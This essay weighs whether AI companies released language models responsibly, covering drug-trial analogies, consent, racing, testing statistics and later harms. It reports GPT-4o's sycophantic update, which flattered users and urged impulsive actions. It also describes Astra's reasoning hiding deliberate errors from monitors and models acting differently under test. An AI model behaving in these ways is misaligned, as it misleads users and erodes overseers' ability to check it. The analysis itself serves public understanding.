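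Medicine is an awkward comparison for anyone who argues that developers must understand how a model works before releasing it. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and metformin is among the most common drugs for type 2 diabetes. Scientists still argue about how each drug works, yet hardly anyone thinks prescribing them is irresponsible.

But both drugs had passed trials before American regulators approved them, lithium in 1970 and metformin in 1994. In a typical trial, researchers give a known dose to patients who have agreed to take part, compare them with similar patients who do not get the drug, and count how many in each group recover or are harmed. A good trial can therefore show what a drug does to people even if nobody knows how the drug works.

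Language models go through nothing equivalent to a drug trial before release. The tests in a system card show what a model can do and how it behaves in chosen scenarios, but they rarely measure how it affects the people who use it. A trial would also be harder to design for a language model, because people use chatbots for almost anything, while a drug has a stated purpose and dose. Unlike a drug, a model might behave better because it is in a trial. It can also harm people who never took part, such as the victims of a hacker who uses it.

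The comparison also gives some support to defenders of early release. Trials miss rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale, much as OpenAI collects reports of faults. But regulators require trials first and don't accept later reports as a substitute. Russell's charge against the AI companies is therefore best limited to the claim that they released systems they did not understand and had not put through anything as informative as a drug trial.

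### Experimenting on the public without consent

Several of the releases were literally experiments, in the sense that developers made them partly to learn from the results. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on errors that ChatGPT's users had flagged. Under its policy of "iterative deployment", the company releases successive models, learns from their use and corrects the faults that appear.

University and hospital researchers who experiment on people generally have to tell them the risks, get their consent, and submit the plan to an independent board that can reject it. No such board reviewed ChatGPT, and even the safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI did not review the Indian trials of GPT-4 beforehand.

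This charge also weakens the companies' main defence, which is that a model's risks become apparent only when people use it. If that is true, more research in the lab might have achieved little, which is a problem for critics whose case relies on that research. But it also implies that the companies were using the public to find out what their products would do. A company can make this defence without contradicting itself, but it then has to explain why the usual protections for people in experiments do not apply.

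Users' consent is a fair answer to part of this argument. Nobody had to use ChatGPT, and OpenAI warned users in its launch post that the chatbot might give false answers and comply with harmful requests. Consent is a less convincing defence of the Bing chatbot, because Microsoft could not have warned users about behaviour it had not foreseen. Participants in drug trials also accept some unknown risks, but researchers tell them that such risks exist, watch them closely and have a plan for stopping the trial.

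People who never used the product did not agree to its risks. Still, requiring everyone affected to agree would forbid far too much. A new model of car puts pedestrians at risk, and no manufacturer asks them first. Instead, societies let public bodies decide on everyone's behalf, for instance through safety standards, licences and rules on who pays for the damage. When ChatGPT launched, hardly any public body had made such a decision about language models.

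The best version of the charge is more about authority than individual consent. The signatories of the pause letter wrote that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Someone can accept this without thinking ChatGPT was especially dangerous. It would be a reason for public rules even if every company had tested its models well. Philosophers have proposed conditions that an experiment on a whole society would have to meet.

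### Harms that people already knew about

Some of the industry's best-known critics rejected the pause letter. In 2021 four of them, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, had published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together according to how they tend to occur, without reference to meaning. The paper warned that such systems absorb prejudice from huge collections of text that nobody has properly examined, that people readily mistake fluent writing for understanding, and that training uses a great deal of energy. Its proposals included weighing these risks before building a model, and choosing and documenting the training text carefully instead of taking in whatever is on the web.

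The pause letter cited this paper in support, but Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, objected within days. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from what people and companies do with automated systems. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as methods for telling real media from synthetic, but thought these were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and the treatment of workers.

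Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports two further objections from Mitchell. She thought it unclear what would count as "more powerful than GPT4", which is a serious problem for a pause that outsiders are supposed to verify. She also argued that the letter's priorities served the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk's foundation is a major donor, and that many people were not in a position to ignore the harms already happening.

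This argument needs fewer assumptions than Russell's, because it does not depend on whether a model has goals or on an estimate of some future catastrophe. It also does not assume that the risks were unknown, since these authors had described many of them more than a year before ChatGPT came out. On this view, companies went ahead despite harms that researchers had already documented, and further study of the model's inner workings would have been irrelevant.

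This criticism is also less clearly a reason to delay release. A company might answer much of it by documenting its data, paying its workers properly and accepting responsibility for what its product does, and still release the model on the same day. Since these harms are often limited and come alongside benefits, critics have to show that the harms outweigh the benefits in a particular case.

The objection to the phrase "digital minds" was a good criticism of the letter's wording but a weaker criticism of its concern. Astra is dangerous in the wrong hands because it can break into well-defended software, and the damage would be the same whether or not it has anything like a mind. In 2023 it was still reasonable to regard such abilities as speculative, since GPT-4 was poor at turning a software weakness into a working attack.

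Critics are still divided over whether to focus on present harms or future catastrophes. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2026 that Anthropic had, since its first safety policy, focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing products, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People have already used Anthropic's Claude in fraud schemes, in attempts to write malware and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal data from the Mexican government. The data theft shows that the two concerns now overlap, since it is a present harm that arises from the kind of hacking ability that worries people about the future.

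### Starting a race

A release can do damage even if it harms no users, because it shows other companies that there is a market and puts pressure on them to launch sooner and test less. Testing the model cannot reveal this danger, because it depends on how competitors respond. OpenAI was aware of it in 2023, when it gave the risk of a race as one reason for holding back GPT-4.

Once several companies are competing, each can honestly argue that delaying a release would lose it customers and achieve little. That defence is less persuasive from a company that helped create the competitive pressure. This is probably the strongest part of the case against the releases, though it is hard to tell how much any one company contributed to the pressure, especially when others were already building similar models.

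NPR reported that in the week of 16 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the competition between AI companies as a "race dynamic in the fog of war", called this a bad thing and said it was a time for more caution.

Recently Anthropic has faced the strongest criticism of this kind. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). It then became one of OpenAI's main competitors. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigned and accused AI companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

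On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its main charge is that Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it.

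The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include people who would normally be opponents, such as Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

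The number and fame of the signatories show little about whether any particular release was irresponsible. Someone who wants faster AI and someone who wants a ban can both dislike a company that seems to say one thing and do another. Some signatories also have ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Hendrycks was its outside safety adviser when it launched Grok 4 without a safety report. These ties are a reason to judge the charges by the evidence behind them rather than by who signed.

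Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites an investor filing in which Anthropic disclosed that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code and that the company might "imminently" reach its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. The critics have a strong case that Anthropic is moving quickly towards something it regards as dangerous, but none of this concerns a release. A company could build better AI using only models it deploys internally, so a rule requiring study before public release would not prevent it.

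The charge about weakened pledges is more relevant to release. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the world could end up less safe. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the new policy contains no check that a model must pass before deployment, and that it requires Anthropic to hold back only if the company is in the lead.

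Anthropic answered such criticism in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision. At the stock market launch on 19 November, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that the systems are safe and will stay under human control. He also said the company would not give in to business or political pressure.

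If Anthropic keeps this promise, it will do much of what its critics ask. But Amodei promised more in the speech than the company had left in its written policy nine months earlier, and outsiders cannot check whether the confidence he mentioned is justified. Shareholders may also press for speed. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model for extra tests, the founders and employees could together neutralise the trust meant to protect the company's mission.

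In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares, who posts as So8res, says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. He argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei called in September for companies to slow frontier development, but critics accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken some of the laws that would have slowed both it and its competitors.

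## Could the safety research have been finished before release?

Researchers can answer some safety questions without releasing a model to the public, as critics who say that a company should have waited assume. For example, a company can pay a thousand volunteers to use a chatbot for a month and measure how they change. But no realistic amount of testing can rule out every rare fault, and academics often cannot start studying a model until the company releases it.

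### OpenAI's case for learning from use

OpenAI was already defending release as a way to learn about safety when GPT-3 was its main product. *Language model safety and misuse*, the company's review of about two years of giving developers access to its models, says that deployment taught it far more about safety than research alone could have. It reports that misuse often took different forms from the ones OpenAI had feared most, and that the company had found limitations in the existing tests.

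Three weeks after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because the company cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. It said that hosting the model itself lets it watch for misuse and build safeguards against what people actually do.

OpenAI had given a longer-term reason that February in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It wanted to release weaker systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. This was meant to minimise situations in which developers have only one chance to get it right. OpenAI also expected a gradual transition to give people and governments time to try the technology, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were fairly low.

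Only part of this argument is about research. A company can find many faults by letting a small group use a model, but a society gets used to chatbots only if a lot of people use them. Someone could therefore think that OpenAI should have done more research first and still see some value in letting the public use a weak model before a strong one.

OpenAI did not present real-world use as a substitute for testing. In February 2023 it said it was important for companies like itself to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and in April it accepted that safety work might sometimes need longer than the six months it had spent on GPT-4. It also wrote that it released new systems gradually to "a steadily broadening group of people". It did this with GPT-4, which went to invited testers and then to paying subscribers, but it opened ChatGPT to the public on the first day.

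### Brundage's objection

OpenAI restated its position in early 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could only practise for that moment by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave its decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 as an example. It now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and believed that the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

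Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had taken part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, accused the company in March 2025 of rewriting this history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Brundage praised most of the post but said that none of the caution over GPT-2 had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and many security experts had thanked the company for it. He considered this an early case of iterative deployment, whereas OpenAI now presented it as the opposite.

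OpenAI's 2019 *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* supports him. The company planned to release the largest version of the model within a few months, but said that findings from a research partner, or malicious use of the next-largest version, could change the plan. OpenAI was learning from how people used a smaller model before it released a bigger one.

Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the post treated concerns as alarmist, so that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and otherwise a company should keep releasing models. Such a rule would be very hard on people who warn of risks, because the best evidence about a model comes from studying it, and hardly anyone outside the company can do that before release.

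Brundage inferred that rule from OpenAI's choice of example. OpenAI did not state it, and wrote in the same post that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise and that it might limit some future models to trusted users or controlled settings. It referred readers to its safety framework and system cards for its criteria on when to deploy a model. Brundage's inference is still reasonable, because if the lack of a disaster after GPT-2 shows that the caution was excessive, almost any successful precaution will look excessive afterwards.

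Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often, with minor changes each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a lot from their predecessors. I think this is the weakest point in OpenAI's case, and GPT-6 Astra is a good example.

 

The new model's written reasoning revealed far less about deliberate errors than its predecessor's did. Experience of monitoring the older model was therefore a poor guide to monitoring the new one. OpenAI discovered the change through an experiment before release. The company had acknowledged in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

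### How many tests would rule out a rare fault?

Mathematics supports OpenAI's claim that it can learn only so much in a lab. Suppose testers run *n* conversations that resemble real use, and none goes wrong. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally set the upper limit for *p* at the value that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, the expression is close to e^(−*pn*), which equals 5% when *pn* is about 3. The upper limit is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

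The table applies the rule to a chatbot that handles a billion conversations a day.

| Conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A thousand testers who each held 50 conversations a day would reach three million conversations in 60 days and three billion in about 164 years. If they saw a single failure, they would need about 4.7 million conversations, rather than three million, to rule out a failure rate above one in a million.

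Computers can simulate conversations much faster than people can type them, so producing enough conversations to study is no longer a great obstacle. Making them representative is harder, because nobody knows before release what the public will ask. Newer models can also behave differently when they are being tested.

OpenAI partly got around this with Astra by replaying coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. This gave it realistic tests before release, but only because it had records of how people used those models. That is a point in favour of learning from use, though the users here were OpenAI's own staff.

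The calculation is no excuse for missing common faults. If a fault occurs in one conversation in a hundred, 500 representative conversations have a better than 99% chance of revealing it. Red teamers search for faults deliberately, so they may find a one-in-a-million fault in an afternoon. But when they find nothing, their results can't be used to set an upper limit on how often faults occur in ordinary use, because they were not sampling ordinary use.

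A company can also get millions of real conversations without releasing a model to everyone. If it gave the model to 1% of the users in the example above, they would hold three million conversations in about seven hours. But someone still has to notice the failures. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor their deployed AI for accuracy, changes in performance and misuse. Among small firms the figure is 9%. Most of these organisations do not build the models, but many of the faults will appear in their products.

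### A trial that could have come first

Some of a chatbot's effects on its users can't be seen in their conversations. The best-known attempt to measure such effects is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI of whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier. The researchers enrolled 2,539 American adults and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of these, 981 completed the study.

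The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. A third of the participants typed to the chatbot, a third spoke to a version with a neutral voice, and a third spoke to a version with a warmer, more expressive one. Within each third, some people could talk about anything, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were grateful for, and some received an impersonal one, such as how history shaped technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

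On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other explanations, such as holidays or the time of year. They could compare the chatbot versions with more confidence. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though these advantages faded with heavier use. Discussing personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than free choice of topic.

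People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and depended on it more. This result worries people most, but it is also the hardest to interpret. No one was assigned to heavy use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot for that reason. The association with loneliness was small, a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4.

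OpenAI could have run almost all of this trial before a mass release. The participants were paid volunteers who gave informed consent and used accounts that the researchers supplied and configured. An ethics board approved the plan. Each person who finished received $100, for a total of about $98,000. The trial lasted 28 days, and recruitment and analysis take longer, but the work could plausibly have fitted into a period like the six months between GPT-4's training and its launch. The results appeared more than two years after the release of ChatGPT and ten months after the release of GPT-4o, the model used in the trial.

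A trial before ChatGPT's launch could even have been better in one respect, because every volunteer would have been new to it and a comparison group could not have used it at home. In the actual trial, nearly half of the participants already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week. Researchers can still include people who do not use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to Replika, an app that offers an artificial companion, for three weeks while others played word games.

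However, a company that ran only a short trial before launch might have been falsely reassured. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. But people can feel relief right after a conversation and still become more dependent over a month.

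Even the four-week trial could not have ruled out rare but severe harm. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. By the rule of three, if none of 981 participants has a severe reaction, the true rate could still be about 1 in 327. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users by early 2025, so that rate would mean about 1.2 million people. The real uncertainty is larger, because more than half of those who enrolled did not complete the study, and some may have left because of a bad experience.

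To study unusual users, researchers needed a product that was already popular. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million real conversations, without anyone reading them. The study also collected 4,076 survey replies. Part of its sample came from people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice feature on at least one day. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. A trial of ordinary volunteers would probably have included few such people.

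Some harms may also take longer to appear than any company would wait. Williams and Scurrell argue that dependence and the loss of skills build up over months of use, and that a fixed check of a model's answers before release cannot detect them. They add that internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who may not see how a child or a confused older person would understand the same reply. The MIT and OpenAI trial had a similar gap, since it included only adults. These are good reasons to keep studying users after a release, but weaker reasons for skipping the month-long trial beforehand.

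### Research that waits for the release

Outside researchers can rarely study a model they have no access to, so their research often begins only when the model is released. A company that promised to delay release until academics had studied its model would need to give some of them access beforehand.

EleutherAI, which began as a group of online volunteers, used this problem as an argument for release. Before ChatGPT existed, it set out to build a model like GPT-3 that anyone could download. It argued that some important safety research requires a large trained model, because researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and some abilities worth studying appear only in larger models. GPT-3 had been in use without a catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size could not end the world. It wanted researchers with little money to be able to do this work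 before more dangerous models arrived.

EleutherAI accepted that this reasoning has a limit. It wrote that it would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". Its argument works well for a model no stronger than those already in use, but it gives little guidance on models between GPT-3 and that limit. It also offers little support to a company that releases the strongest model in the world, since nobody has yet had a chance to see whether such a model is safe.

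Another reply is that researchers can have access without everyone having it. OpenAI shared GPT-2 with research partners while it was still withholding the largest version, and in 2019 the company expected a combination of staged release and sharing with partners to become "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". The drawback is that whoever runs such an access programme also decides who gets in, and EleutherAI wanted to help people whom a company might never choose. That is a reason to choose researchers more fairly, but it does not show that the general public needs the model at the same time.

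### Slow papers and scarce computing power

Earlier access alone would not be enough, because academic research is slow and has fallen further behind the models. Gabashvili found that the median age of the newest model in a publication more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, before falling modestly in 2026. Studies with simpler methods were not significantly more up to date, and neither were those that used software instead of people to mark the answers.

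Medicine has a similar problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that by the second quarter of 2026, the newest model family named in each medical publication was on average about 18 months old. That average had been rising by nearly a month every quarter. Medical researchers do move on to newer models, and the average would have reached about 33 months if they had kept to the same mix of model families as in 2023.

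Gringras measured the delay in 12,668 papers by capability instead of time. At the time of testing, the best model in the median paper scored 10.45 points below the strongest available model on an index of general capability. This is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the median gap was growing by about four points a year. Most papers do not give their test dates, so the 10.45-point figure depends heavily on estimated dates. In the 746 papers that gave the date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

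The smaller figure still leaves a problem for anyone who relies on academic papers to judge a new release. In about half of the abstracts, the conclusions were about "AI" in general instead of the models the researchers had tested. A reader could easily take a reassuring result about a weak model as evidence about a strong one.

Money may explain part of the lag, though Gringras did not establish why researchers chose the models they did. Academics can no longer afford to build a leading model. Ganguli and colleagues recount that around 2012 a graduate student could train one of the largest AI models of the time on a desktop computer for a few thousand dollars. GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars in 2020, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions. In early 2022 the largest language models that anyone could download for free were between a tenth and a hundredth the size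 of the largest in industry. Developers have since released the weights of much stronger models, so academics no longer have to build their own, but they still need expensive chips to run and study them.

Thorough testing also takes a lot of computing power. A university group with a server of eight A100 chips would need nearly three years to repeat one part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra. Ganguli and colleagues proposed shared computing facilities for researchers, and pointed out that governments have paid far more for physics, including $5 billion for the Large Hadron Collider. Such facilities would let academics test downloadable models properly, but they would also need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model.

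## What harm followed, and would earlier research have caught it?

ChatGPT's sudden turn to flattery in April 2025 is the harm that research before release would most clearly have prevented, because a simple test could have exposed it. The effect of chatbots on people in distress is harder to determine. Disinformation has so far done less visible damage to elections than many people feared in 2019. AI-assisted cyberattacks rose sharply in autumn 2026, although researchers had expected them.

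| Harm | Did anyone predict it? | Has anyone measured it? | Could a test before release have found it? | Would delay have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Yes, by 2019 | Partly, in a few elections | Persuasive writing yes, effects on elections no | Little sign of it so far |
| Flattery | Yes, by 2023 | The behaviour yes, the damage to users no | Yes | Yes, a few days might have been enough |
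| Distress and dependence | Yes, by 2023 | Signs of distress yes, their cause no | Bad replies yes, rare or slow effects no | Probably, if the company had tested the replies |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, repeatedly | The rise yes, AI's share of it no | Yes, and tests did find the ability | Only if defenders had used the time |

### Disinformation

OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce false news. Early experiments gave it some reason to worry. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University showed people articles written by GPT-2, and 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times, according to OpenAI. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would.

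Software was also poor at recognising the model's writing. OpenAI thought a useful detector had to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but existing ones reached the low to mid-90s. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

These experiments measured whether the text was convincing. To change an election, a false story also has to reach many voters and alter what they do, and studies of the 2024 elections found little sign of that. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. It found no evidence that they changed a result. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major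 elections. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert influence campaigns that had used its models, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

Meta and OpenAI have an interest in reporting low numbers, and all these counts miss machine-written text that nobody recognised. Researchers at Clemson University found a less reassuring case, a propaganda site with Russian links that began using GPT-3 in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them about as persuasive as its earlier ones. The fear that language models would make propaganda cheaper to produce was correct, but this does not necessarily win it many new readers.

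Conversations with language models may be more dangerous than fake articles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the more persuasive versions tended to make more false statements. A company could run an experiment like this before a release to learn how well its model changes minds in a paid study, but not whether anyone would manage to use it on an electorate. The quiet elections of 2024 are also weak evidence of what the stronger models of 2026 could do.

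### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and praised them whether or not they deserved it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

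The fault came from the stage of training that rewards a model for good replies. The reward combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by people. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

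OpenAI put the update through its usual review. The automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly name flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

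OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. Without a test for flattery, the company had to weigh a few testers' bad feeling about an update against its good scores. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and a week later said this had been "the wrong call".

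By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' reactions that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. The company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

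The flattery was foreseeable. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had shown in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, so training on people's preferences can make a model more flattering. OpenAI's published rules for its models also discouraged flattery. A tester could have given the old and new versions the same few hundred bad business plans and counted how often each one praised them. This would probably have taken less than a day, without releasing the new version to the public.

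The public exposed the fault in two days, and hosting the model let OpenAI undo it in another two. Defenders of learning from use can cite this, but user feedback had also helped cause the fault, and OpenAI overruled its testers because of the trial with real users. A company can draw the wrong conclusion from use if it measures only whether people like the product.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It has not published an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

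### Distress and dependence

In *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, recalls telling audiences that they could imagine flattery going very wrong. After a family sued OpenAI over their 16-year-old son's suicide, he wrote that "we no longer have to imagine". The boy died on 11 April, two weeks before the flattering update, so that version cannot have caused his death. His case raises the question of whether ordinary versions of ChatGPT also harm vulnerable people, and how often.

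The largest set of figures comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. The numbers of people in the table are based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The last column compares GPT-5 before and after an update that OpenAI made with help from more than 170 clinicians.

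| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard in hard tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% |

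Some people appear in more than one row. The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, or 0.05%, those errors would account for most of the 0.07% of users with apparent signs of psychosis or mania. The system also misses some people who are in crisis. OpenAI warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improved.

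Even perfect figures would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many in crisis for other reasons. Some may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and some may get better advice from it than they would have found alone.

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in August 2023 that chatbots might feed the delusions of people prone to psychosis. He and his colleagues later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region and found 38 whose notes suggested that chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. Staff record chatbot use only if it comes up, so the true number is probably higher. But some of these delusions might have grown worse without a chatbot.

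McBain and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation RAND, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, but they did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. This kind of study can show that a reply is bad, but not what the reader did next. Only a trial that randomly assigns people can show cause, and the month-long loneliness trial by MIT and OpenAI had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one made people lonelier.

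A company can test replies like these before release. OpenAI already tested for suicide and self-harm, but it added other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard tests only in October 2025, almost three years after it launched ChatGPT. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for the update, a manageable amount of work for a company of that size. OpenAI had some excuse for starting late, since it said in May 2025 that people had used ChatGPT much less for deeply personal advice even a year earlier.

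The old GPT-5 did better in ordinary use than its score of 27% suggests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, 39 to 52% fewer undesirable replies, and agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. Still, earlier tests would probably have led to better replies, which could plausibly have helped some of the people who received them.

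### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use programs that connect a language model to hacking tools, feed the results back to the model and let it choose the next step (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Security testers originally developed such programs to check their own defences. Artex, the program causing most concern, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

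Japan has published the most detailed numbers. *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent data leaks through unauthorised access from the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, shows that businesses reported 166 such leaks in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October. The 1,264 leaks reported from April to September were already slightly more than the 1,256 that Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives for the whole previous financial year.

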